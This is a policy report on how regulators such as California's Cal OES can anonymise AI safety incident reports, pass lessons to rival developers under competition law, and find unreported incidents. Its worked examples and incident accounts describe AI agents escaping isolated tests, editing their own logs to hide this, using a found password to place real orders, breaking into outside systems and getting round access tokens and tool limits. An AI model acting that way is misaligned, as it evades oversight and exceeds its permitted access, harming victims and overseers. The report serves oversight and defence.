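A third detail would raise the probability to 99%. A rival that knows it wasn't responsible starts at 20% and reaches 67% after one detail and 94% after two.

A second detail in a report does the most to identify the developer when it is independent of the first. A test with 1,200 agents will also have a large computing bill, so a reader who knows the number of agents learns little more from the bill. An editor who removes the bill but leaves in the number of agents therefore does almost nothing to hide the developer's identity.

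Readers who guess correctly 62% of the time would blame the wrong company in the other 38% of such cases, and that company could lose customers over an incident it did not cause. The risk is greater if one developer is already notorious. Suppose readers think that a notorious developer causes half of all incidents and each of the other five causes a tenth. If an anonymous entry contains no revealing details, they should put the chance that the notorious developer was responsible at 50%, whoever actually was. Even if a detail fits the responsible developer eight times better than any of the others, they should still put the chance at 29% for the notorious developer, against 47% for the responsible one. Naming the responsible company in the report would remove this suspicion of the others.

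### The details that reveal most

| Detail | How a reader can use it | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Match it to an outage, a victim's announcement or a pause in training | The half-year, or no date |
| Model features | Compare them with what developers publish about each model | "A general-purpose model" |
| Scale | Rule out companies that don't run tests that large | "Many agents" |
| Evaluation partner | Look up which developers work with that partner | "An outside tester" |
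| Vocabulary | Recognise terms from a company's own safety framework | Plain English, written by the intermediary |

California's law makes some of this matching easier. A developer that releases a frontier model must publish its release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it produces and its intended uses, according to the text on the California Legislature's site. Large developers must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing the model's catastrophic risks. A reader can compare these documents with an incident report and rule out every model that doesn't fit.

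A report's vocabulary can identify a company even after the intermediary has removed every name. This is easy to overlook because staff use their own company's terms without thinking. For example, a report that used "ASL-3", a level in Anthropic's safety framework, would point to Anthropic. The intermediary should therefore rewrite reports in its own words, which also removes the habits of style that can identify an author.

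Kolt and colleagues would share the names of a developer's cloud providers, the locations of its data centres and the hardware it trains on only with governments. These details are commercially sensitive, and they also identify the developer. In the German case, the use of Microsoft's cloud helped to do this.

Readers can also use other companies' public statements to narrow down who an anonymous report is about. After Anthropic said that it had searched its transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites, it was no longer a likely source of any anonymous report of such a breach. An intermediary can't control such statements, and a company may make one after the report is public.

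### Why the usual statistical tools fail

Statistical agencies have published figures about small groups for decades and have developed several ways to protect the people and companies in them. Most of these methods hide each person or company among others, which is difficult when the group has only six members.

**k-anonymity** requires each published description to fit at least *k* candidates. If *k* is 3, every entry must be vague enough to fit at least three of the six developers, and a reader could still have a one in three chance of guessing correctly. The method also fails to protect information that is the same for every candidate. If a regulator reports that no developer filed anything, readers know that each developer filed nothing, even though the report names none of them.

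**Minimum-count rules** let an agency publish a total only if enough companies contributed to it, often at least three. With a minimum of three, California would have to leave the total blank in a year when two developers filed reports. But if the agency publishes a zero when no company reports, readers can infer from a blank that one or two companies did.

Under **dominance rules**, a regulator withholds a total if one company accounts for most of it, because that company could subtract its own figure to learn about the others. Suppose California publishes a total of five incidents. A developer that filed three can work out that its rivals filed two. If another developer filed those two and they share their figures, both know that nobody else filed any. A developer that filed the only report in a year learns from the total that none of its rivals filed any.

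Outsiders can work out the count for a single year by subtraction when published periods overlap. If one publication gives seven incidents for 2027 to 2029 and the next gives nine for 2027 to 2030, there were two in 2030. An agency that combines years should therefore use periods that don't overlap.

**Differential privacy** adds random noise to a figure before publication. A parameter, ε, limits how much any single incident can affect the result. At ε = 1, including an incident changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most *e*, or about 2.7. For a count, the usual method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a standard deviation of

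$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon} = 1.4$$

The noise would hardly matter in a count of 1,000 hospital admissions, but a state might have only one or two critical safety incidents. More than a third of the time, the published figure would be off by more than one, so legislators often couldn't tell a year with one incident from a year with three.

That amount of noise also protects only a single incident. If a developer might file up to five reports, the agency needs five times as much noise (a standard deviation of about 7) to hide whether the developer filed any. Noise also does not protect the written account of what went wrong, which is what another developer needs most.

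### Experiments on re-identification

Most experiments on re-identification concern people. In 2000 Latanya Sweeney estimated that date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode were enough to single out 87% of Americans, although Philippe Golle later put the figure at 63%. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, studied film ratings that Netflix had released, without names, from about 500,000 subscribers. An attacker who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings, two of which could be wrong, and their dates to within two weeks could single out that subscriber's record in 99% of cases.

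This worked because the data were sparse. Each subscriber had rated a small selection of thousands of films, so hardly any two had rated the same combination. Incident reports are similarly sparse, because a test can go wrong in many ways and each report describes one of them in detail.

Those attacks relied on data arranged in columns, but language models can now identify people from ordinary prose. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing details that might identify them. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) gave 24 of the interviews with scientists to widely available models that could search the web. The models linked six of the 24 (25%) to specific scientific publications, and in some cases this identified the scientist. They had no list of candidates and had to search among all published researchers.

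Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They chose users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so that the answers could be checked. They then removed direct identifiers from the profiles and comments and asked an AI agent to identify each user. It correctly identified about two-thirds of them, and about one in ten of the names it offered was wrong. People who link their accounts this way are probably easier to find than people who try to stay hidden. A model with a similar error rate on safety reports would regularly implicate innocent developers.

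There is less evidence about companies. In 2019 Kerstin Vokinger and Urs Mühlematter linked anonymised Swiss court rulings about drug prices to public information on medicines, and worked out who was involved in 84% of the cases they studied. This is the closest parallel to AI incident reports, because the number of drug companies is limited and they publish a lot about their products. But *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger and colleagues, 2024) found that language models struggled to name people in anonymised Swiss rulings, although they did well on Wikipedia articles with the names hidden. This may be because much more had been written elsewhere about the people on Wikipedia.

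Identifying one Netflix subscriber among 500,000 takes about 19 bits of information, while identifying one developer among six takes 2.58. Studies of re-identifying people therefore understate the risk to AI companies in one respect, because there are so few developers. But most of these attacks match anonymous text to public information, and a near miss inside a company may have left no public trace, so the studies may also overstate the risk. The risk is probably greatest for incidents with outside victims, and much smaller for failures that only the developer saw.

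Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether de-identified AI incident reports can be traced to their source, but a regulator could run one cheaply. It could ask a language model with web search, and a few engineers who have worked at several developers, to name the developer behind each of 30 draft entries. Random guessing among six equally likely developers would get about five right, with a standard deviation of two. Ten or more correct answers would be strong evidence that the entries reveal too much. The regulator should also record how often testers were confident but wrong.

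The regulator should run the model on its own machines, because sending a confidential draft to a commercial model might give the report to one of the six developers. The web searches could also reveal what the report is about, so a saved copy of relevant public pages would be safer than a live connection.

### California's first annual report

California will have to deal with these problems from 1 January 2027, when Cal OES must start producing an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 doesn't define "anonymized" or "aggregated". Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) says that the office will publish these reports, but the law only requires it to produce them and send them to the Legislature and the governor. The state's online register of agency reports, State of California's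 *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first as due on 1 January and has a column for a link to each one. SB 53's exemption from public-records requests covers the original incident reports but doesn't mention the annual report, so the public will probably be able to see it even if Cal OES doesn't publish it.

Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. These exclusions don't cover a developer's reputation or identity, so only the requirement that the report be "anonymized" could protect them. The law doesn't specify which readers the report must be anonymous to, so an entry that the public couldn't trace might comply even if every rival recognised the source.

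The first report may have little to anonymise. Cal OES has said that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If the total is zero, the public will learn that no developer had filed a report that the office reviewed, which would be useful to know but wouldn't prove that nothing had happened.

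If there are only a few incidents, even a simple table could reveal too much. SB 53 has four types of critical safety incident, and each report includes whether the event involved internal use of a model. A table broken down by both would have eight cells, so with three incidents, at least five would be empty and most of the others would probably contain a single event. Cal OES would do better to give one total and describe the causes separately.

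Readers may also misunderstand what the total counts. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. If a developer and a member of the public report the same event, the office has to decide whether to count one incident or two. A developer trying to subtract its own reports from the total would need to know how the office counts such events.

The attorney general must produce a second anonymised report, also annual from 2027, about what employees have disclosed under the whistleblower rules. For this report, the law specifically protects the employee's confidentiality. But readers can compare the two reports. If the first describes a deceptive model and the second describes an employee's complaint about one, a developer that recognises the incident may also guess who complained. The rules cover only staff who work on these risks, who may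 be a small team. The two offices should therefore check each other's drafts before either report goes to the Legislature.

California's court cases will give readers more information they could use to trace anonymous entries. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. If the complaint or later evidence gives the date and method of an attack, a reader could match those details to an entry.

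### One entry at three levels of detail

Suppose that on 9 March 2027 a developer runs a hacking test with an outside firm. The developer intends to keep about 900 agents off the internet and isolated from each other, but they can all write to the same internal software store. The agents use it to get online, then edit their activity logs to hide this. A monitor raises an alert, but the on-call staff close it as harmless, and the agents continue for two days. Suppose also that Cal OES accepts this as a case of deception under SB 53.

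The table gives three ways to describe the incident. It assumes that the reader initially considers six developers equally likely to be the source, that three of them use a shared software store, and that the date and the number of agents each fit the true source as closely as the details in the earlier example did.

| Draft entry | Chance that a reader assigns to the right developer | What another engineer could do |
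|---|---|---|
| **Category only.** A model deceived its developer to get round monitoring. The incident involved internal use. | 17% | Very little |
| **The lesson.** Agents in a supposedly isolated test reached the internet through a software store they could all write to. They edited their own logs to hide this. Staff had closed an alert as harmless. | 33% | Stop agents writing to shared services, keep logs where agents can't edit them, and require a second check before anyone closes an alert |
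| **Full account.** On 9 March, about 900 agents in a hacking test run with an outside firm reached the internet through a shared software store. They edited their logs and continued for two days after staff closed an alert. | 97% | All of the above, and estimate how quickly such an incident can spread |

Nearly all the practical advice is already in the second version. The third adds the date and the number of agents, which mostly help readers identify the company. In this case, the regulator can remove much of the identifying detail and still give engineers most of what they need.

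Some reports are harder to anonymize. If the failure involved a safeguard that only one developer uses, describing the safeguard would identify the developer. Rivals would have less to learn from the report because they don't use that safeguard, but they might be planning to adopt it. Sometimes the identifying detail matters to a few companies. If the outside firm's test software caused the escape, its other clients need to know immediately, and the regulator could tell them privately without naming the firm in the public entry.

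The 33% figure applies to readers who know only what is public. A former employee who was on call that week would recognise the second version immediately, and a journalist who had spoken to such an employee might too.

California's law may not allow the second version, because an anonymised account of one incident is arguably not "aggregated". Cal OES could instead report how often each cause appeared, such as "in two of the three incidents, staff had closed an earlier alert". An engineer would learn less about how the failures combined, but would still know what to check first.

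### When anonymity fails

A regulator could delay publication. California's annual cycle already does this, since an incident that Cal OES reviews in February 2027 may not appear until January 2028. Delay doesn't make the source harder to identify, and more information may come out in the meantime. It does give the company time to fix the weakness and reassure customers. But other developers keep running the same unsafe tests until they hear about the problem, so a regulator should send out the lesson straight away and delay only the full account.

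Regulators could pool reports over several years or across jurisdictions. If California received three reports a year, it would have twelve after four years, which might be enough for a simple table, but the oldest lessons would by then concern models that developers had long since replaced. Combining reports from several states could avoid the wait. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California, New York and Illinois all require reports of "critical safety incidents". However, one event may have to be reported to all three, so adding their totals would often count it three times, and the reports would still come from the same few companies. Adding European reports would help more, because the EU's Code covers more kinds of event.

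California could also receive more reports by changing its own rules. A panel that Governor Newsom convened recommended in November that the state expand incident reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. More reports would make totals safer to publish, but would do less to anonymize detailed accounts, because a description that fits only one developer identifies it however many other reports there are.

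An editor can combine several similar incidents into one composite account, as medical case studies sometimes do. This makes the account harder to match to a single event, but it can also mislead. If the software store comes from one incident and the edited logs from another, an engineer may prepare for an attack that never happened. It is safer to change the setting, keep each sequence of cause and effect intact, and tell readers that the account is a composite. The editor also needs several similar incidents, which California may not have.

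Releasing reports only to a closed group of developers keeps them from the public and most journalists, and an agreement can restrict how members use them. But the members are rivals and are among the readers best able to identify the source of a report. The group should assume that they will identify it, and should rely on its rules about how reports are used.

A regulator could name the developer and rely on the law, rather than anonymity, to protect it. In the earlier example of a $50 million cost of disclosure, removing the name could save up to $20 million. If customers leave in proportion to how likely they think it is that the report is about the company, one revealing detail cuts that saving to $7.7 million and two cut it to $1.4 million. The model clause in the previous section saves the company $7 million whether or not anyone identifies it, so the clause is worth slightly less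 than anonymity after one revealing detail and much more after two.

The two protections cover different losses, so a regulator can use both. But it shouldn't make a report less useful to hide a name that readers will work out anyway. When an incident has an outside victim, as the Hugging Face and Medicare attacks did, the victim or the press will probably reveal the developer, and naming it in the official account will at least clear the other five. Anonymity is more likely to last for near misses that nobody outside the company saw. The regulator could publish the second kind of entry for those, and let the developer read the draft first and point out any detail that would fit only its own systems.

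## Passing lessons to other developers

An incident may not appear in California's annual report for almost a year, so a regulator also needs faster ways to pass on lessons. The table lists five forms of outgoing information and how each could work.

| Form | Recipients | Speed | Detail | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent alert | Developers and evaluators that may have the same fault | 1 to 2 days | What to check and what to switch off | Protecting the recipient's own systems |
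| Technical indicator | Security teams and their monitoring software | Hours | Network addresses, file names, the text of a jailbreak | Detecting and blocking attacks |
| Test that others can run | Developers and approved evaluators | 2 to 6 weeks | The task, the set-up, the failure rate and the number of runs needed | Finding the fault, but not training models to pass |
| Root-cause account | Developers, evaluators and governments, with a shorter public version | 1 to 3 months | The chain of events, the repair, and any repairs that failed | Improving safeguards |
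| Yearly summary | Everyone | Once a year | Totals and common causes | No limit |

Urgent alerts go out before anyone is sure of the cause, so some will be mistaken. That is tolerable if following an alert takes a developer an afternoon. A regulator should be much more certain before it advises anyone to take a product offline.

A technical indicator is a detail that software can search for. Security companies can exchange indicators of ordinary cyberattacks automatically because they use common formats. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop wanted common formats for AI incidents too. Indicators go out of date quickly because an attacker can change address in minutes, and a reworded jailbreak may get past a filter that blocks the original.

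A test stays useful for longer because it looks for the weakness itself. But AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions, so one clean run proves little. Suppose that agents with a certain weakness escape in 2% of runs. The chance of seeing at least one escape in *n* runs is

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

If a rival's system escapes in 2% of test runs, a developer that runs the test ten times has only an 18% chance of seeing an escape, and may wrongly conclude that its system is safe. It needs 149 runs for a 95% chance, so the regulator should send that number with the test. The regulator should also withhold a second version of the test, because a developer could train its model to pass the first without fixing the weakness.

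Root-cause accounts should include failed fixes, such as OpenAI's in early July 2026, because another developer may be planning the same fix. A yearly summary comes too late for most engineers, but legislators can use it to see which causes recur.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) already exchange information directly, under a March 2025 agreement that covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Information about threats can include who the attackers might be and how they operate. The capabilities include helping to make biological weapons, carrying out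 cyberattacks and acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses for the information its members receive. Members may use it to detect threats, plan their response to incidents, evaluate models, improve safeguards, do safety research, write internal safety policies, monitor for misuse, and find weaknesses in their own systems. They may also use it to develop models more safely, which includes generating training data to close a known safety gap.

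These terms would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the agreement mentions both cyberattacks and autonomy. They fit some of the attack's lessons less well. In June, for example, an on-call team at OpenAI saw an alert and let the test continue. That was a failure of procedure, and not obviously a vulnerability, a threat or a capability. A regulator could help most by passing on lessons of this kind.

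About a year after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the shared material to write guidance and build evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, questions whose answers could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

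Outsiders can't check much of this because the Forum hasn't published how many items members shared, who contributed them, how long each company waited before sharing them, or which safeguards changed as a result. One company could have supplied nearly everything while the other five mostly read it. The Forum could publish the number of items in each category, the typical delay, and the proportion that led to a repair without revealing any jailbreaks.

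Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) gives the most specific example, citing people familiar with the matter. The three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors' attempts at distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. This shows that rivals can cooperate to protect their own products, but it is much weaker evidence that they would tell each other about embarrassing failures.

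Governments and non-members don't appear to receive anything under the agreement. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers first, and in May 2026 it was still exploring how to share with governments. Individual members can brief officials separately. xAI isn't a member, so if Anthropic reported a jailbreak to the Forum that also worked on xAI's models, xAI would have to learn about it some other way.

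### Deciding how much detail to send

A full account of a safety failure can help an attacker repeat it, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six recipients and 33% with 40. The usual remedy is tiered disclosure.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a three-tier system for deciding what the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models, should tell their counterparts in other countries. An institute would check whether the information includes a company's secrets, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If neither is true, it would share the information. If either is true, it would withhold the information for now, though it might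 still tell a trusted ally. It would decide unclear cases one at a time.

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Detailed evaluation methods, early research results, test results for released models |
| "High Trust": don't share widely | Test results for unreleased models, model weights, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |

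Thurnherr's most restricted tier includes the reports that other developers most need, but she allows that institutes might share less detailed versions. A regulator should therefore classify each fact in a report separately. It should also review the classifications, since in her scheme test results become easier to share once the model is on the market. Her tiers rest on judgement, and she wrote them for governments. Unlike an allied government, a rival developer can use a trade secret to win customers.

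*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* gives a more precise way to divide a report. It draws on a workshop where 22 experts discussed models that estimate the risk of an AI-assisted attack. Some suggested that a risk model's structure is often more useful to share than its numbers, which may be more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere. The paper also records support for giving recipients different levels of detail according to their security clearance or legal mandate.

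In the earlier example of agents that escaped through a shared software store, the structure is the chain of events, and the numbers are how often each step worked. Other engineers can block the route without the numbers, but an attacker could use them to choose the most promising route. Other developers do need the failure rate, though, to know how many times to run a test. The regulator could send it to them and leave it out of the public version.

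*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) gives an example from security. A company could tell the public that its protections are good enough to meet its commitments, and tell the government exactly what they are.

Withholding detail also has a downside. If attackers already share a jailbreak openly, hiding it from a small developer protects nobody. The regulator should check for public copies before it restricts a report.

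A safety report can also help a rival build a more capable model. Suppose agents got round a safeguard by leaving each other notes, and the notes also helped them solve more problems. An engineer at a rival might copy the technique to improve its product. Thurnherr points out that safety research can make systems more reliable, so the line between safety and capability is often unclear. The regulator can describe the fix but leave out the technique, and recipients can keep the report within their security teams. Neither precaution is complete; for example, a researcher who has read about the technique will still know it when she moves to another team.

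### What competition law lets rivals tell each other

Competition law applies because companies that meet to discuss safety could also agree to compete less. The main US statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. ProMarket, an economics and policy publication, notes that exchanging information can be illegal even if nobody fixes prices. The risk depends heavily on what the companies exchange.

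| What rivals exchange or agree | Likely risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a jailbreak, or addresses used in an attack | Low | It is technical and reveals little about commercial plans |
| A fault in a test, and how to repair it | Low | Each company can decide separately what to do |
| Test results for an unreleased model | Medium | They may reveal how good the product is and when it will be ready |
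| Release dates, prices or computing costs | High | Rivals can use them to coordinate |
| An agreement to delay a model | High | It restricts what customers can buy |
| An agreement not to exceed the legal minimum for safety | High | It stops companies competing on quality |

A European case shows how technical cooperation can turn into collusion. Carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. Similarly, AI developers could lawfully share a better monitor, then break the law by agreeing not to install it until a regulator required it.

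Lawyers disagree about agreements to slow development. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat them as agreements to restrict output. Clubic quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe promote competition. Developers can warn each other about a faulty test without resolving this disagreement.

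**Using an intermediary.** An intermediary reduces the risk because it can remove dates, costs and plans before rivals see a report. Belfield suggests using a third party or a government process when companies need to share commercially sensitive information about security. But a court could still find collusion if developers used an intermediary to pass on their release plans. The intermediary should therefore tell developers what to check, let each one decide alone whether to pause, and keep a record of what it sent.

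A closed group can harm competition by leaving others out. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to a powerful model for finding security flaws. ProMarket argues that these organisations gain an advantage because they can secure their products before outsiders can. A regulator can avoid much of this problem by sending safety alerts to any developer, however small, that accepts the conditions for using them.

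No US law gives AI developers a general antitrust exemption for sharing safety information, but officials have said that ordinary safety cooperation doesn't need one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, referred to that statement and offered to meet with frontier developers. Developers can also describe a planned collaboration to the department and ask whether it would object, though a private plaintiff could still sue regardless of the answer.

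The companies disagree about how much sharing the law prevents. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying Bloomberg, reported in September that the three companies had been holding safety talks for weeks and that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver. Anthropic's chief executive has asked for one. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues, partly from off-the-record remarks by developers' employees, that the law isn't clear enough for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at rivals. Those remarks don't establish how much sharing the law prevents, because a company that would rather not share could use the same legal worry as an excuse.

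Official attitudes can also change quickly. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the antitrust division's previous acting head, said the division was monitoring information sharing in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Written guidance would last longer than an official's remarks, but the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reported in July 2026 that the agencies had finished consulting on a replacement but hadn't issued one. In October, the Justice Department was still considering new guidance, according to Mondaq.

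Two groups used that consultation to ask for safe harbours that would protect companies from competition law, but not from liability for an incident. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for one covering cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. The research centre ICLE proposed one for companies with a combined market share of up to 20%, or 25% for joint research. The largest AI developers together probably exceed those limits, so this safe harbour would be of little use to them. ICLE also proposed separate protection for sharing cyber threat intelligence, which would suit them better.

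Existing statutes only partly protect AI developers from antitrust liability when they share safety information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange cyber threat information without violating antitrust law, but it doesn't cover much of what AI developers need to tell each other. Holland & Knight notes that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives only partial protection. It reduces the damages that registered research ventures can face but doesn't make collusion legal.

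In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed a broader exemption. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information about serious risks, including AI-assisted weapons, theft of models, and AI systems that escape human control. This would cover many lessons that fall outside the 2015 act. It comes with several conditions:

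- Companies must share in good faith, with no more than an insubstantial part of the exchange serving another purpose.
- A recipient must use the information for security and have reasonable controls to limit other uses.
- Companies still can't fix prices, divide up markets, organise boycotts or exchange information about prices or costs.
- If they want to agree to delay a model, they must first notify the Justice Department of the risk and the proposed restriction.

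A company that was sued would have to prove that it met the conditions. Even if it won, it would have to pay for the case, so cautious lawyers could still object to informal conversations between researchers. Requiring proof also makes it harder for companies to use safety as an excuse for collusion. The attorney general could seek to stop an exchange that was likely to increase AI security risks overall.

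In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators were trying to attach an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. Asianet Newsable relayed a report that the Schiff–Banks text was already in it. Lawmakers were still negotiating the bill in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and it isn't clear whether the exemption will survive. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies that fear it would strengthen the largest developers.

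**The EU and the UK.** The EU doesn't appear to have a competition-law exemption written for AI safety. It has a general one for joint research, with a 25% market-share limit for competitors, but that doesn't cover a warning about an incident. Developers there would have to rely on the ordinary distinction between technical facts and commercial plans, or send the warning through a public body.

O’Donoghue, in *FCA to facilitate UK bank intelligence-sharing against ‘Frontier AI’ threats*, reports that Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, promised to be "pragmatic" about letting banks share intelligence on financial crime, despite possible concerns under competition law. This informal assurance carries some weight because the authority can enforce competition law in financial services. But it isn't an exemption, and it doesn't cover AI developers. They could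 ask the UK's main competition regulator for a similar assurance.

### From a report to an alert

Suppose on Monday 10 May 2027 a developer finds that 60 of its agents reached the live internet over the weekend while taking a test of office work from an outside evaluator. The test uses practice copies of real websites, but a faulty setting makes its software open the real site whenever a copy fails to load. The agents placed 14 real orders with a parts supplier, using a customer's password they had found in a public document.

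The developer stops the test, saves the logs, and contacts the supplier and the evaluator the same day. It reports the incident to the regulator on Tuesday. By Wednesday the regulator's engineers have reproduced the fault and can warn other developers.

**The supplier, on Monday, from the developer:**

> Our AI agents placed 14 orders on your website on Sunday 9 May, using a customer's password. Please cancel the attached orders and reset that password. We have included a timeline and a copy of every request the agents sent. Our engineers can help you check your systems today, and we will pay your reasonable costs.

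The supplier receives everything about its own systems, but no details of the model. US officials now expect developers to give practical help. After Anthropic disclosed its agents' visa applications, the head of the federal Super Intelligence Force told the company to help the affected organisations patch their systems, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the force also expected redress for those harmed.

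**The evaluator, on Monday, from the developer:**

> When a practice page fails to load, your software opens the live website. The attached file shows which setting causes this and how to reproduce it. Please switch the setting off for all your clients today and tell them to search their logs.

The evaluator needs the exact setting, but not the agents' test scores or the developer's release plans. Rivals using other software don't need the setting. The evaluator's clients can learn of the fault at once without knowing which developer found it.

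**Rival developers, on Wednesday, from the regulator:**

> Some tests that use practice websites connect agents to the live internet when a page fails to load. To check for this, request a page that has no practice copy. If a live page opens, disconnect the test, save its logs and look for requests to outside websites. Before restarting, check that your network blocks every address you haven't approved. Use this alert only to protect your systems. Please tell us by 26 May what you found.

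The advice about approved addresses follows the federal guidance of October 2026, which recommends sending agents' traffic through a monitored gateway. According to The Vanguard USA, the guidance also suggests planting canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. The regulator could add a canary to the test it sends out later. The regulator's alert contains no request that rivals delay their models together and no commercial information they could use to coordinate.

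**The public, on Friday 21 May, from the regulator:**

> [The developer]'s AI agents reached the live internet during a test and placed 14 orders with a business. A faulty setting in the test caused the incident. The business has cancelled the orders, and the test's supplier has corrected the setting. We have told other developers how to check for the same fault.

The federal guidance recommends telling the public as early as feasible. Here the regulator waits until the evaluator confirms that its clients have switched the setting off. The regulator names the developer because the supplier could reveal the name anyway. It doesn't name the supplier or explain how the agents found the password, since other customers may have exposed their passwords in the same way.

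In July the regulator sends developers and evaluators a root-cause account explaining why the faulty setting was on and why nobody noticed the agents' traffic for two days. If a rival replied in May that its own test had the same fault, the regulator should also have asked what that company's agents did while online.

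## Finding what was not reported

When a regulator receives no report of an incident, the developer may have missed it or decided not to report it. A developer may also send a report that leaves out something important. The regulator needs to know which of these happened, because a larger fine won't help if the company never saw the incident, and better monitoring won't help if managers decided to hide it.

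| Failure | Evidence that reveals it | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer didn't notice | Searches of old logs; accounts from victims and outside researchers | Anthropic found out in August that a model had broken into another organisation's system in January |
| The developer noticed but didn't report | Dated alerts and internal messages; whistleblowers | OpenAI had documented the Medicare break-in for at least 29 days before it told Australia |
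| The developer reported incompletely | Raw logs to compare with the report; repeat experiments | Anthropic's July account of three break-ins gave a cause that it later doubted |

In that July account, Anthropic wrote that its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. Its researchers reran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from several points in the incident and added clues that the environment was real. The model mostly kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. In September, Anthropic said it should have avoided such strong claims about what its models believed. A regulator that had closed its investigation in July would have recorded the wrong cause.

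Outsiders can struggle to tell whether a company failed to notice an incident or failed to report it. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, an AI security company, had seen unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July. Anthropic didn't answer the question in its reply, so the office asked again, and also asked whether anyone had kept the network logs and who was supposed to review them. If an engineer saw strange traffic in May and told nobody, the company needs better rules for passing on alerts, but if nobody was looking at the traffic, it needs monitoring.

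### Anthropic's October 2026 disclosures

Anthropic began searching its past tests after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Fortune (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

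The search had missed a set of transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) from tests that also had internet access. Gathering material for METR's outside investigation of the incidents led Anthropic to find them in August, before METR had begun its work. According to SecurityWeek, they included the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known break-ins again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a weak test, because a search that catches only 80% of break-ins would have a 41% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, so the search may do less well on an unfamiliar kind of incident.

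The company next looked for milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a fee or an access token (a digital pass) to reach data
- using link-shortening services to get round limits on the model's tool for fetching web pages

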